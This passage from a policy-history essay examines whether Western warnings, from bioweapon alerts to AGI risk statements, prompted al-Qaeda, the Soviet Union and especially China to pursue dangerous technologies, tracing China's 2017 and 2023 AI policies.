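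The warnings may have done harm even though the programme failed. If al-Qaeda had learned of anthrax's potential only in October 2001, when letters containing the spores killed five people in the United States and made news worldwide, it would have lost two and a half years. By then American aircraft were already bombing Afghanistan, so there might have been no programme at all. But if Tenet is right, the Tokyo subway attack would have led the group to pursue such weapons anyway, and the warnings made little difference.

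One memo also doesn't show how often warnings have this effect. Almost any armed group in the world could receive the same American broadcasts, yet only a handful are known to have tried to prepare a pathogen in the twentieth century. Groups that heard the warnings and ignored them left no memo. The warnings did, however, inspire many hoaxes.

### Flyorov's letter

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet air force lieutenant who had helped discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, looked through foreign journals and saw that the papers on fission had stopped. Western physicists had begun to withhold them after Leo Szilard, starting in early 1939, pressed his colleagues to keep their results from Germany. Flyorov inferred that the work was now secret because it had become military.

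He first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, a senior colleague, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum biography, he got no answer and decided to write to Stalin. His letter of April 1942 urged that research resume and warned that a bomb's effects would be so decisive that nobody would need to ask who was to blame for neglecting the work.

Soviet intelligence learned of the Western bomb efforts before Flyorov deduced them. According to *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, Soviet sources reported soon after the German invasion of June 1941 that Britain and the United States had begun large efforts to build a fission weapon. Moscow had assumed until then that such a weapon was out of reach for the foreseeable future, and the reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. In the popular version of the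 story, Stalin read Flyorov's letter and launched the Soviet bomb project. Scientific Russia's anniversary tribute, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, is more careful, but still puts Flyorov's deduction first and says Soviet intelligence confirmed it afterwards.

In February 1941 Maslov (1941), in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, told the Soviet defence commissar that a chain reaction in uranium looked possible, and noted that most of the recent papers behind this conclusion came from abroad. Maslov and another physicist in Ukraine had also described how a bomb might work and asked the government to start a secret programme. Open Western research had therefore helped to inform a Soviet appeal before Flyorov wrote his letter in response to Western secrecy.

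The Soviet leadership already had the idea of the bomb and reports that others were building one. Flyorov added the judgement of a competent physicist, who had no access to the spies' reports, that the West was at work and that Soviet scientists could do the same. This had some value as corroboration, because an enemy can plant a false report on a spy more easily than it can keep a subject out of several countries' journals. But the gap in the journals had other possible explanations, since the war had also moved many physicists to radar and other urgent work. The editors of a letter from Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, credit both Soviet scientists and the intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to start a "small-scale" programme in late 1942 and early 1943, though no one can say how much of the credit belongs to Flyorov.

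On 28 September 1942, five months after the letter, the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The project ranked behind radar and protecting ships from mines, and Kurchatov, who soon took charge of it, was unsure it was worth doing while the front needed so much.

The Soviet bomb program expanded greatly after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Almost immediately, the Soviet leadership set up a special committee under Beria to get a bomb as fast as possible. A design bureau followed in April 1946, the first reactor ran before the end of that year, and engineers built a plutonium complex in the Urals. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. According to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, the use of the bomb on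 Japan compelled the Soviet Union to step up its research and spying.

Stalin had known of the American project for years, but the explosion showed him that the bomb worked and that the United States would use one. The effect of this demonstration is hard to isolate because the war in Europe had also ended, freeing people and materials, and the Americans now had a monopoly. Still, the Soviet shift from nearly three years of limited work to a crash programme is the best historical support for thinking that demonstrations move governments more than descriptions do.

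### How far the comparison with AI carries

Al-Qaeda had overlooked one class of weapon while pursuing another, and the Kremlin had heard of the bomb but thought it remote. China's position is closer to the Kremlin's. It has large AI laboratories and thousands of researchers who read the same papers as their Western colleagues, so its own scientists can tell officials what might be possible, as Maslov and Flyorov did. A small group may become interested in a new weapon only because of an enemy's remark. In a state like China, a foreign warning is more likely to change how soon officials expect AGI or how they rank it against other kinds of AI. The memo is still relevant to how they rank it, since Zawahiri was also choosing between kinds of weapon.

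The signals also differed in content, since Zawahiri concluded from the warnings that germ and chemical weapons were powerful and cheap, while Flyorov concluded from the journals that rivals were already at work. A warning about AGI conveys that the technology is powerful, but also that it might escape its maker's control. Anthrax also endangers the people who handle it, which is why Rauf looked for vaccines, but a vaccine would have removed most of that danger, and nobody has an equivalent for AGI. So neither precedent can show whether the risk of losing control would restrain someone who reads a warning about AGI. The closest counterpart to what Soviet spies learned is American spending on AI, much of which is public, and Beijing would know about that even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

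A half-believed warning was enough for al-Qaeda because Zawahiri needed only to persuade a council to risk a few thousand dollars. A serious attempt at AGI takes vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and it competes with a government's other priorities. The Soviet record suggests that scientists' appeals and secret intelligence together can persuade sceptical leaders to start a small programme, but that leaders wait for stronger proof before making an expensive commitment. The analogy is weaker where action is cheap. A ministry can add a phrase to a plan or fund a new institute in response to a warning, and private companies may pay for much of the rest.

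Bergen's history includes another way that warnings can arm an adversary. After 2001, American officials were so worried that Iraq might give terrorists unconventional weapons that they invaded it. The war brought some of Saddam Hussein's officials together with al-Qaeda, whose Iraqi branch then set off a series of chlorine bombs. The harm came from how the frightened government behaved, so this case resembles the complaint about export controls and Manhattan Projects more than the claim that Beijing learned something from an essay.

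### When silence is a signal

Flyorov could notice the gap in the journals only because physicists had published freely on fission in 1939 and then stopped. If the few people worried about AGI in the early 2000s had never written about it, nobody in Beijing would have noticed, because there was no earlier literature to compare against. A sudden silence after 2023, when the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a public statement about extinction, would have been conspicuous, and Chinese engineers would have been the first to wonder about it. The researchers who declined to brief officials in Washington created no such gap, because the meetings would have been private and their absence could not be seen from abroad.

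Secrecy about the bomb did protect technical details. In 1942 Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a programme probably existed, but not how to build a reactor or set off a plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union relied on spies for much of that knowledge, and its first bomb copied the American design. Similarly, AI researchers who withhold the details of how to build a more capable system may slow a rival down, even though withholding them hints that they matter. Refusing to discuss the danger of such systems protects no comparable details.

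## AlphaGo, the White House reports and China's 2017 AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that people in China have played for thousands of years. The White House then issued three reports on AI, one of which mentioned the fear that machines could drive humanity extinct. In July 2017, sixteen months after the match, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This sequence is the best documented case of Western signals coming before a Chinese national commitment on AI.

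According to DigiChina's translation, the State Council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and reach a world-leading level overall by 2030. It aimed to expand the core AI industry from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion yuan (almost $150 billion) in 2030. The plan also covered schools, courts, farms, policing and weapons.

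The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | A State Council science plan makes smart sensors and robots priorities |
| 2015 | The State Council issues its "Internet+" guidelines |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes a report on the future of AI and a research strategy |
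| December 2016 | The White House publishes a third report, on automation and the economy |
| March 2017 | AI enters China's Government Work Report; the science minister promises a national AI plan |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top player, in China |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the plan |

Most of the Chinese dates come from *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017), a Wilson Center brief published a month before the plan. Ke Jie's defeat cannot have prompted the decision to write a plan, because the minister had announced that decision two months earlier, but the defeat could still have affected the plan's contents or funding. Lee Sedol's defeat and the American reports both came early enough to have influenced the decision.

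### What two professors told The New York Times

The main evidence for AlphaGo's influence is a New York Times article, Mozur (2017), *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the newspaper that Lee's defeat had a "profound impact" on the country's politicians. They compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race, and said it opened the way for new funding.

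The professors were well placed to know, since they helped shape the plan, according to The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017). But they were anonymous, so nobody can ask them which politicians they meant or how they knew what had influenced those politicians. Academics in a newly favoured field may also like a story in which the leadership suddenly saw its importance. Quartz, The Verge and Axios, in *China declares AI war with U.S*, repeated the claim, but they all took it from the Times, so it still rests on the testimony of two people.

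Other accounts make stronger claims on weaker evidence. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, also wrote of a "Sputnik Moment", in a passage of his book *AI Superpowers* that the Asia Society reproduced. He was describing entrepreneurs and investors in Zhongguancun, the city's technology district, rather than the government. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center cites the same book for the claim that China's drive began with Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat of the world's Go champion. That claim is second-hand, and it isn't obvious that an investor would know how Xi reacted.

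Beijing stopped live video of Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo at the last minute, and its reasons are unclear. Axios interpreted the decision as an attempt to hide a champion's humiliation. If so, officials cared a lot about the result. However, Google had brought AlphaGo to China, where its main services were already blocked, and the censors may have objected more to the company than to the result.

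Still, the professors' account is plausible. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, Gregory Allen pointed out that Sputnik alarmed Americans because it showed both that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. He argued that AlphaGo did the same for China with AI, and many of the country's leading computer scientists went to watch in person. An essay about the dangers of superintelligence could convey that AI was critical, but not that China was behind. Like Hiroshima for the Soviets, AlphaGo showed that a rival already had something that worked.

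AlphaGo could only play Go, however. A leader impressed by it had learned that machine learning was powerful and that Western companies were ahead, but this is well short of believing that a machine might soon do every kind of mental work.

### The American reports

The case that the White House reports prompted China's plan rests largely on Elsa Kania, an analyst of China's military technology who helped translate the plan. She told the New York Times that the American plans and policies of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* (2018), the article that quoted her, described the Chinese document as remarkably similar to the Obama administration's. Both governments wanted to fund more long-term research, train more students in AI, recruit more experts from abroad, and have companies share more of their data and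 technology.

These similarities prove little, because almost any government that asked its scientists what an AI strategy needed would hear about money, students, foreign talent and data. The person who wrote "seemingly" also knew the text closely, so the word is a real hedge.

The plan's own account of its reasons is better evidence. In its opening survey of the strategic situation, the State Council wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security and were hurrying out their own plans. It put this ahead of economic growth and social needs. It named no country, but the White House had published its research strategy only nine months earlier. A later briefing for top Chinese officials, which DigiChina translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, put the United States first in a list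 of countries with national AI strategies. So Beijing noticed foreign plans and used them to justify its own, although a government that had already decided to act would also have found them useful as a justification.

The reports could also have shown Chinese readers how Washington saw China. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, cited AI's "strategic importance" as a reason to watch developments abroad for early warning of important changes. According to Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research*, the accompanying research strategy noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of deep-learning papers and in the number that other researchers cited. Paul Scharre wrote in his preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that American leaders had also presented AI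 as a major part of the Pentagon's effort to renew its military dominance. This may have mattered more to Chinese military officers than reports on jobs and research grants.

By the time China responded, the American plans had lost much of their backing. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2017, proposed cutting federal support for science, and Allen counted a 10 per cent cut to the National Science Foundation's already small AI budget. In early 2018 AI experts in American industry and universities complained that the White House had done little to follow up. If the reports did spur China, they did so as statements of intent, without the American government having to carry them out.

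### What Beijing had already planned

China's government had been supporting parts of AI for a decade before AlphaGo, mostly under other names. One account traces the policy to the State Council's science plan of February 2006, and then to a 2012 plan for smart manufacturing that covered industrial robots. Although the three-year AI plan of May 2016 came out two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, its drafters wrote it to carry out the State Council's 2015 guidelines on "Internet+", a programme for spreading internet technology through the economy, according to the opening lines of CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The plan already covered deep learning, driverless cars, robots and AI chips. The five-year plan for science, covering 2016 to 2020, listed "artificial intelligence 2.0" among its priorities.

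Chinese authorities had also announced funding for AI before the July plan. In February 2017 China's main economic planning agency said it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu, and in June the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry. Mozur, who reported the professors' account of AlphaGo, also wrote that the July plan formalised a focus on AI that was already widely known in China.

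The analysts who translated the plan mostly explained it by domestic needs. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, Rogier Creemers places it in a long tradition of central planning. The party identifies the main tension of the period and breaks it into smaller problems for officials to solve. At the time, that tension was between people's material needs and the country's lagging productivity. Since Deng Xiaoping, leaders have looked to science and technology for many of the solutions. Creemers thought AI was meant to contain health costs in an ageing country, ease traffic in the largest cities and make civil servants more accountable. He said the plan was not a moonshot, because it had no single clear objective, and compared it to a wish list for Santa. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe parts of the bureaucracy.

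Paul Triolo and Graham Webster added a motive that officials would not have stated publicly. The Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence, and it and its allies stood to gain from a plan that tied AI to nearly every other science programme and gave the ministry a new office to run. The State Council also wanted AI to forecast threats to social stability, help the police and strengthen the armed forces.

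Foreign advisers made the economic argument to Chinese leaders directly. In March 2017 Dominic Barton (鲍达民), the head of the consultancy McKinsey, told the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting of officials and foreign executives, that the country needed a new source of growth as its supply of workers shrank. His address, *中国人工智能的未来之路* ("The future path of China's AI"), began with AlphaGo, which he thought had proved that machines could think as well as people or better. He mentioned in half a sentence that some feared humans would build machines they could not control, then said it was beyond dispute that AI could transform society. This is very close to what the alerting argument predicts, because he set aside the danger and focused on AI's power. But by power he meant productivity, and he was not trying to warn anyone.

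Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, told Xinhua that the plan was a major step in China's strategy of growth through innovation (*AI development plan shows China's vision*, 2017). This is weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, since an official announcing a national strategy would be unlikely to credit a foreign company's board-game program.

China's domestic motives for wanting AI had existed for years, so they do not explain why it became a national strategy in 2017. The foreign signals help explain the timing. A ministry short of influence, advised by professors who wanted funding, would have found AlphaGo and the American reports very useful in arguing for its own plan. On this reading, the signals turned AI from an item under manufacturing and the internet into a priority in its own right. Without them, the next five-year plan, due in 2021, would have been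 an obvious occasion to make that change, and other countries were writing AI strategies in the meantime. A fair guess is that the signals sped up the change by a few months to three years.

### What part the warnings played

None of the evidence so far concerns catastrophic-risk advocacy. If such advocacy influenced the plan, it most likely did so through the White House, because *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* discussed superintelligence, including the idea of an intelligence explosion and the fear that it would leave humans "extinct at worst". But the report also said that general AI was at least decades away and that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy".

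The passage reflected a good deal of lobbying. The White House had received 161 responses to its request for public comment, including some from people who worked on catastrophic risk. MIRI, a California institute that studies how to keep superintelligent AI under control, collected several of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). It had also made its own submission, and it called the White House's resulting report very promising. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four technical research topics, such as how to stop a system from resisting interruption, but did not use them to argue that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. The main association of AI researchers replied that most of its field doubted the prospect of superintelligence, and that successes like AlphaGo had misled people into thinking machines had general intelligence.

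A Chinese official who studied the American report would therefore have read the warning alongside the US government's opinion that it could be ignored for now. In terms of the four steps, the message may have reached him, but in a form that discouraged belief. President Obama took much the same line in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He thought it prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, but said it was still a reasonably long way away.

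The plan itself barely mentions AGI, if at all. The State Council's Chinese text, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), uses *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, only once. The phrase appears in a box of eight research topics, at the end of an entry on big data, and refers to mathematical models and theories. DigiChina's translators rendered it as "common AI". The same box uses *tongyong* for computing methods that apply widely, which suggests that the drafters meant general-purpose techniques.

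Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was available in Chinese by then, under the title *Chaoji zhineng* (超级智能). Those four characters appear in the plan only by accident, inside a longer phrase about large-scale computing facilities, next to a mention of supercomputing centres. The closest the State Council came to the idea was a call for systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Those were to be hybrids of people and machines working together, which is very different from a machine that replaces its makers. The sentence is therefore weak support for Johnson's reading of the plan as the implicit start of a pursuit of AGI.

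Omissions from the plan are stronger evidence than omissions from a short Politburo readout, because the plan runs to 28 pages in English and is detailed enough to encourage smart watches and earpieces. If the drafters had been struck by the idea that one machine could decide who rules the world, they would probably have hinted at it, unless they thought it too sensitive to print. Instead they treated AI as something to use in every industry and public service, much like electricity.

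If the warnings affected the plan at all, they may have made it more cautious. The State Council listed job losses, harm to privacy and strains on law and ethics among AI's risks, and said AI development must be "safe, reliable, and controllable". It also called for research with other countries on *jiqiren yihua* (机器人异化), which DigiChina translated as "robot alienation". The phrase could refer to robots turning against their makers. But it is too vague to trace to Bostrom or anyone else, and it could as easily have come from films as from philosophy.

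The warnings could still have influenced China indirectly. Oliver Habryka thought the AI safety community's ideas had helped to bring about DeepMind, and Quartz noted that as late as 2014 people had expected a victory like AlphaGo's to take another decade. If both are right, the community may have helped to bring forward the event that impressed China's politicians. But the warnings would then be several steps removed from AlphaGo, and it was the program that impressed the politicians, not the warnings.

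### The book on Xi's shelf

In his 2025 talk, Beall recalled watching Xi's 2018 New Year's address from his Pentagon office and noticing computer scientist Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* on the bookshelf behind Xi. Beall and other Defense Department leaders took the book as a clear sign of the stakes.

Domingos's book, published in 2015, is about machine learning and the search for a single algorithm that could learn anything from data. That idea is close to AGI, so the book is a better clue than a general work on technology would have been. The White House report of October 2016 had cited it for its division of AI researchers into five "tribes". But the book is not a warning about catastrophe, and its place on Xi's shelf is weak evidence that he read it, let alone believed it. His staff prepare these broadcasts carefully and may have chosen the title to show that the leadership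 was up to date. The speech also came five months after the plan, so the book's appearance can't show what prompted the plan.

Beall's memory is better evidence about the Pentagon than about Xi. American officials saw the cover of an American book on Chinese television and drew strategic conclusions from it, without knowing whether Xi had read the book.

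## ChatGPT, the 2023 warnings and the Politburo's first mention of general AI

The State Council's 2017 plan barely used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (AGI or general-purpose AI). The Politburo first used it on 28 April 2023, in the readout of a meeting on the economy. By then ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, had been out for five months. About a month before the meeting, researchers and technologists had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The release and the letter came so close together that the first step is to check the dates.

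| Date | In the West | In China |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | | The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opens |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 13 February 2023 | | Beijing's city government promises to help firms match ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The pause letter appears | Baidu demonstrates its own chatbot, Ernie Bot |
| 11 April 2023 | | The internet regulator publishes draft rules on generative AI |
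| April 2023 | | Beijing's city government publishes a draft AI plan |
| 28 April 2023 | | The Politburo mentions general AI |
| 23 May 2023 | | Beijing's city government issues 21 measures on general AI |
| 30 May 2023 | Experts publish the one-sentence statement on extinction | Xi chairs a national security meeting that discusses AI |

The extinction statement came too late to influence the Politburo's sentence or the city's measures. China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) dates the measures to 23 May, and the city announced them at a technology forum on the day the statement appeared, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). The statement is also very unlikely to have prompted Xi's security meeting, because officials would have set the agenda beforehand. The pause letter came too late to influence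 the city's February promise but early enough to influence the Politburo. The dates do not rule out an effect from older warnings, such as Bostrom's book.

### A sentence about industry

The Politburo told officials to "value the development of general AI, foster an innovation ecosystem and guard against risks". Xinhua's English readout, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), places this at the end of a paragraph on modernising industry, after electric cars, charging points and power grids. The next paragraph is about consumer demand.

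Some evidence supports reading the phrase as AGI. Xinhua's translators wrote "artificial general intelligence". Zheshang Securities (2023), a Chinese brokerage, told investors the same day that the term mainly meant machines that think like people and can do many kinds of work, as people do. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the side that believes China is racing argues that hardly anyone in the field was talking about anything else that spring, so leaders who chose such a term must have discussed human-level machines.

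But the state broadcaster's same-day report, CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), translates the phrase literally as "general artificial intelligence", which fits either meaning. Two state outlets thus gave foreign readers different translations. The context suggests that the Politburo meant a tool for industry. Even Zheshang Securities, which had described a machine that thinks like a person, recommended that investors watch smart cars, household appliances, elderly care and four similar sectors.

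The readout's warning about risk is milder in Chinese than in Xinhua's English, which has China "remaining on high alert against risks" and could look like an echo of the pause letter. The Chinese uses the same verb, *zhongshi* (重视, to attach importance to), for general AI and for risk prevention. The language is also routine, since the same readout calls for preventing risks in banks, insurers and trust companies. At the time, officials were working on the risk of what a chatbot might say. *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation* (Cao, 2023) reported on 11 April that the regulator's draft rules would require a security assessment before release. The South China Morning Post described the rules' purpose as keeping out content on subversion, violence and pornography.

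The party newspapers that explained the term suggested different meanings. *Economic Daily*, a state-run paper that explains the party's economic policies, quoted the Politburo and defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", as Heide notes. This is closer to AGI, because autonomy and creativity go beyond versatility, although the definition doesn't compare the machine with a person. The later *People's Daily* article, which separated general-purpose from specialised AI, said the general-purpose kind was still in its "early stages". That description fits ChatGPT better than a machine that can match people at nearly everything, because it implies that the technology already exists.

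*People's Daily* ranks higher than *Economic Daily*, but its article was an opinion piece, and *Economic Daily* specialises in the subject of the meeting. The disagreement suggests that the leadership had not given the party press a definition, perhaps because it had no precise one itself.

The ministries' next steps are better evidence of what the Politburo meant. According to ChinaTalk, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made general AI a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. If the ministry had thought the Politburo wanted AI that could determine who holds power, it would surely have asked for more processors. The Politburo therefore probably meant general-purpose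 AI, though individual leaders may have had something more ambitious in mind.

### Beijing's 21 measures

Heide describes Beijing's city government as leading the implementation of the new national policy. The city issued its measures less than four weeks after the Politburo met, but much of the work was older. Its draft AI plan for 2023 to 2025, which is in the April folder of its website, already included a "computing power partner" scheme for renting capacity from cloud companies. The Politburo met on the last Friday of April, and the draft does not cite the meeting, so officials had almost certainly written it beforehand. The Politburo's sentence gave the existing project more authority.

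The draft also set a target for a first form of general AI to emerge by 2025. The phrase probably did not mean AGI, because the same list of goals includes a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan, annual growth of at least 10 per cent and five to ten new start-ups valued at over a billion dollars. Officials who expected a machine to equal people at nearly all intellectual tasks within two years would be unlikely to set a growth target for the local AI industry.

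The May measures begin with computing power. The city wanted Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre to pool capacity and offer it at subsidised prices, with priority for teams in Beijing building large models. Heide notes that one document called the need for computing power "urgent", when American export controls had made advanced chips scarce. In its English summary, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) also promised two public computing centres and a platform to manage capacity across several clouds.

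The next measures covered data and included collections of Chinese text for training models, a "data partnership" of nine initial members and a crowdsourcing platform for labelling. The city also promised to support research on more efficient training of large models, reasoning and systems that act as agents. Six measures covered uses in government services, medicine, science, finance, self-driving cars and city management. A parallel scheme enlisted 39 partners, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*.

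OpenAI and its Western rivals had built their models with computing power, text and better algorithms, and the city was clearly following their approach. Its interest in benchmarks for evaluating models also seems borrowed from them. Heide discusses the benchmarks under safety, and safety researchers do use such tests, but the city put them in its chapter on building large models rather than the one on supervision.

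The security assessments have a domestic origin. They applied to models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those that could sway public opinion on a large scale. Chinese internet regulators had used this wording for online services since 2018. The wording describes a threat to the party's control of the public, not to human control of machines.

"Intent alignment" is the only item that might come from the warnings. It means getting a model to do what people actually want, and Heide calls it a critical pillar of safety research at some leading companies. Researchers who feared losing control of advanced AI did much to develop the methods. But the same methods turned a program that predicts text into a chatbot that follows instructions, so any company trying to copy ChatGPT needed them. *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向* (Liu, Hu, Chen and Zhang, 2023), a Chinese review of large models, treats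 alignment with human preferences as a separate research topic from safety and control. City officials could have taken up intent alignment without sharing the researchers' fear, or even knowing about it. The city left the item out of its English summary, so it was probably not meant to impress foreign readers.

Other places followed with their own policies. Shenzhen announced AI funds totalling 100 billion yuan on 31 May, according to Huanqiu's news report *人工智能产业布局提速*. Experts in the same report were already warning against rushing in and duplicating projects. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that policies on AGI or large models from the country's three biggest AI hubs mainly aimed to speed up development, with some provisions on ethics and testing. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's 2025 study session wrote that the national government responded to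 ChatGPT by widening access to computing power and data instead of concentrating resources on a few chosen AGI companies.

### What ChatGPT explains

The city of Beijing's promise in February is the clearest evidence that ChatGPT moved officials before the pause letter existed. Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the municipal economy bureau, in a white paper published less than three months after ChatGPT came out, promised to back leading technology firms in building models to match it. *Large models benchmarking ChatGPT to be built* (Yang, 2023) adds that the city would explore a system for governing AI's safety and ethics. So more than a month before anyone signed the letter, the city's officials had already paired ambition with caution, as the Politburo would in April.

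In the summer of 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told a conference in Beijing that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. He expected it to change labour, production and the world economy. The title of a paper on national security by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, included in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, attributes AI's new features to "the Rise of ChatGPT".

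ChatGPT was unavailable in China, but Chinese companies then gave officials similar services to support and regulate. Baidu, Alibaba, NetEase and SenseTime had all launched one by the time the Politburo met. After years of crackdowns on technology firms, the leaders used the same meeting to encourage large platform companies to "explore and innovate", and their favorable mention of general AI fits this change of tone. The companies needed chips and data, which were the first two subjects of Beijing's measures.

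Some official support came from policies already under way. In December 2022 the party's annual economic conference called for faster AI research and wider use of AI, probably too soon after ChatGPT's release for the chatbot to have been the main reason. In early April 2023 the science ministry announced an office for AI planning. The Beijing Municipal Government's drafting note for its AI plan cites national AI policy as background, although Chinese officials would write that about almost any local plan.

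### The institute that came first

China had a state-backed organisation devoted to general AI more than two years before ChatGPT. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who had worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in September 2020, according to a Chinese brochure about him and the institute. In 2021 he set up special undergraduate classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, Jamestown Foundation, 2025) reports that the city government and two national ministries backed the institute. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities, which is much closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot.

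*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes another case. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan planned to build a general AI platform as a basis for AGI that China could control without relying on foreigners. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Peking University researchers founded another institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist.

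These scientists already thought AGI was worth pursuing before ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings, and they were not copying OpenAI. Zhu's slogan was "small data, big tasks", and he thought a machine would become generally intelligent by acting in a real or simulated environment instead of learning from vast amounts of text. The city's measures reflect this work, promising support for "new paths" to general AI, including general agents, AI in physical bodies and AI modelled on the brain.

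Older warnings might have encouraged Zhu, since Bostrom's book was available in Chinese before he returned to China. But he had spent decades studying vision and cognition at American universities, where he had many other sources for the idea. The idea also had little political effect without a demonstration, as no Politburo readout mentioned general AI for more than two years after his institute was founded. Zhu and his colleagues gave officials a vocabulary and experts to consult, while ChatGPT gave the leadership a reason to take up the subject in the spring of 2023.

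### Did the letters matter?

The letters had Chinese readers. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has advised the government on AI governance, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. He fits Duff's description of academics who pass foreign debates on to regulators. His signatures show that he found the warnings credible, but not that he used them to argue for more spending or that any minister listened.

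The official texts give other reasons for acting. The Politburo readout, the city's draft plan and its summary of the measures mention neither letter. As with AlphaGo in 2017, this is only weak evidence that the letters had no influence.

The party could have said what it did at Xi's security meeting on 30 May even if nobody in the West had mentioned extinction. The meeting's concern was "political security" and the governance of data and AI. An official newspaper's summary of the meeting included a call for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable, the same three qualities the State Council had demanded in 2017. The meeting can look like a response to the warnings because *AI in China* (2023), an Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor, reported it alongside the extinction statement, and because Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was visiting China at the time.

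Beijing's February promise, the companies' chatbots, the regulator's draft rules and Zhu's institute would all have existed without the pause letter. The Politburo would probably still have mentioned general AI at its April or July review of the economy. Without ChatGPT, it is hard to see why the Politburo would have raised the subject that spring. The pause letter would probably not have existed either, since it was a response to the new chatbots.

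## Western essays on AGI in China's technology press and military newspaper

Four long works published in the West between June 2024 and January 2026 explained how AGI might change the balance of power between countries, which the much shorter pause letter and extinction statement had not done. The four works influenced the debate in Washington, and Chinese technology writers summarised them for a large audience in China. All four combine forecasts of superintelligence with warnings of disaster and discussion of rivalry with China, so the summaries show which of these themes the writers passed on to Chinese readers.

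Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, made the fullest study of this coverage during a seasonal fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He had learned to read standard written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong. For each work, he collected mainland media sources and examined how they framed it, what they left out and how many views they attracted. His final set had 61 primary sources.

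| Work | Main argument | Chinese articles | Likely readers | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | America should keep its lead through a state AI project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported |
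| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

### Who read the essays, and why

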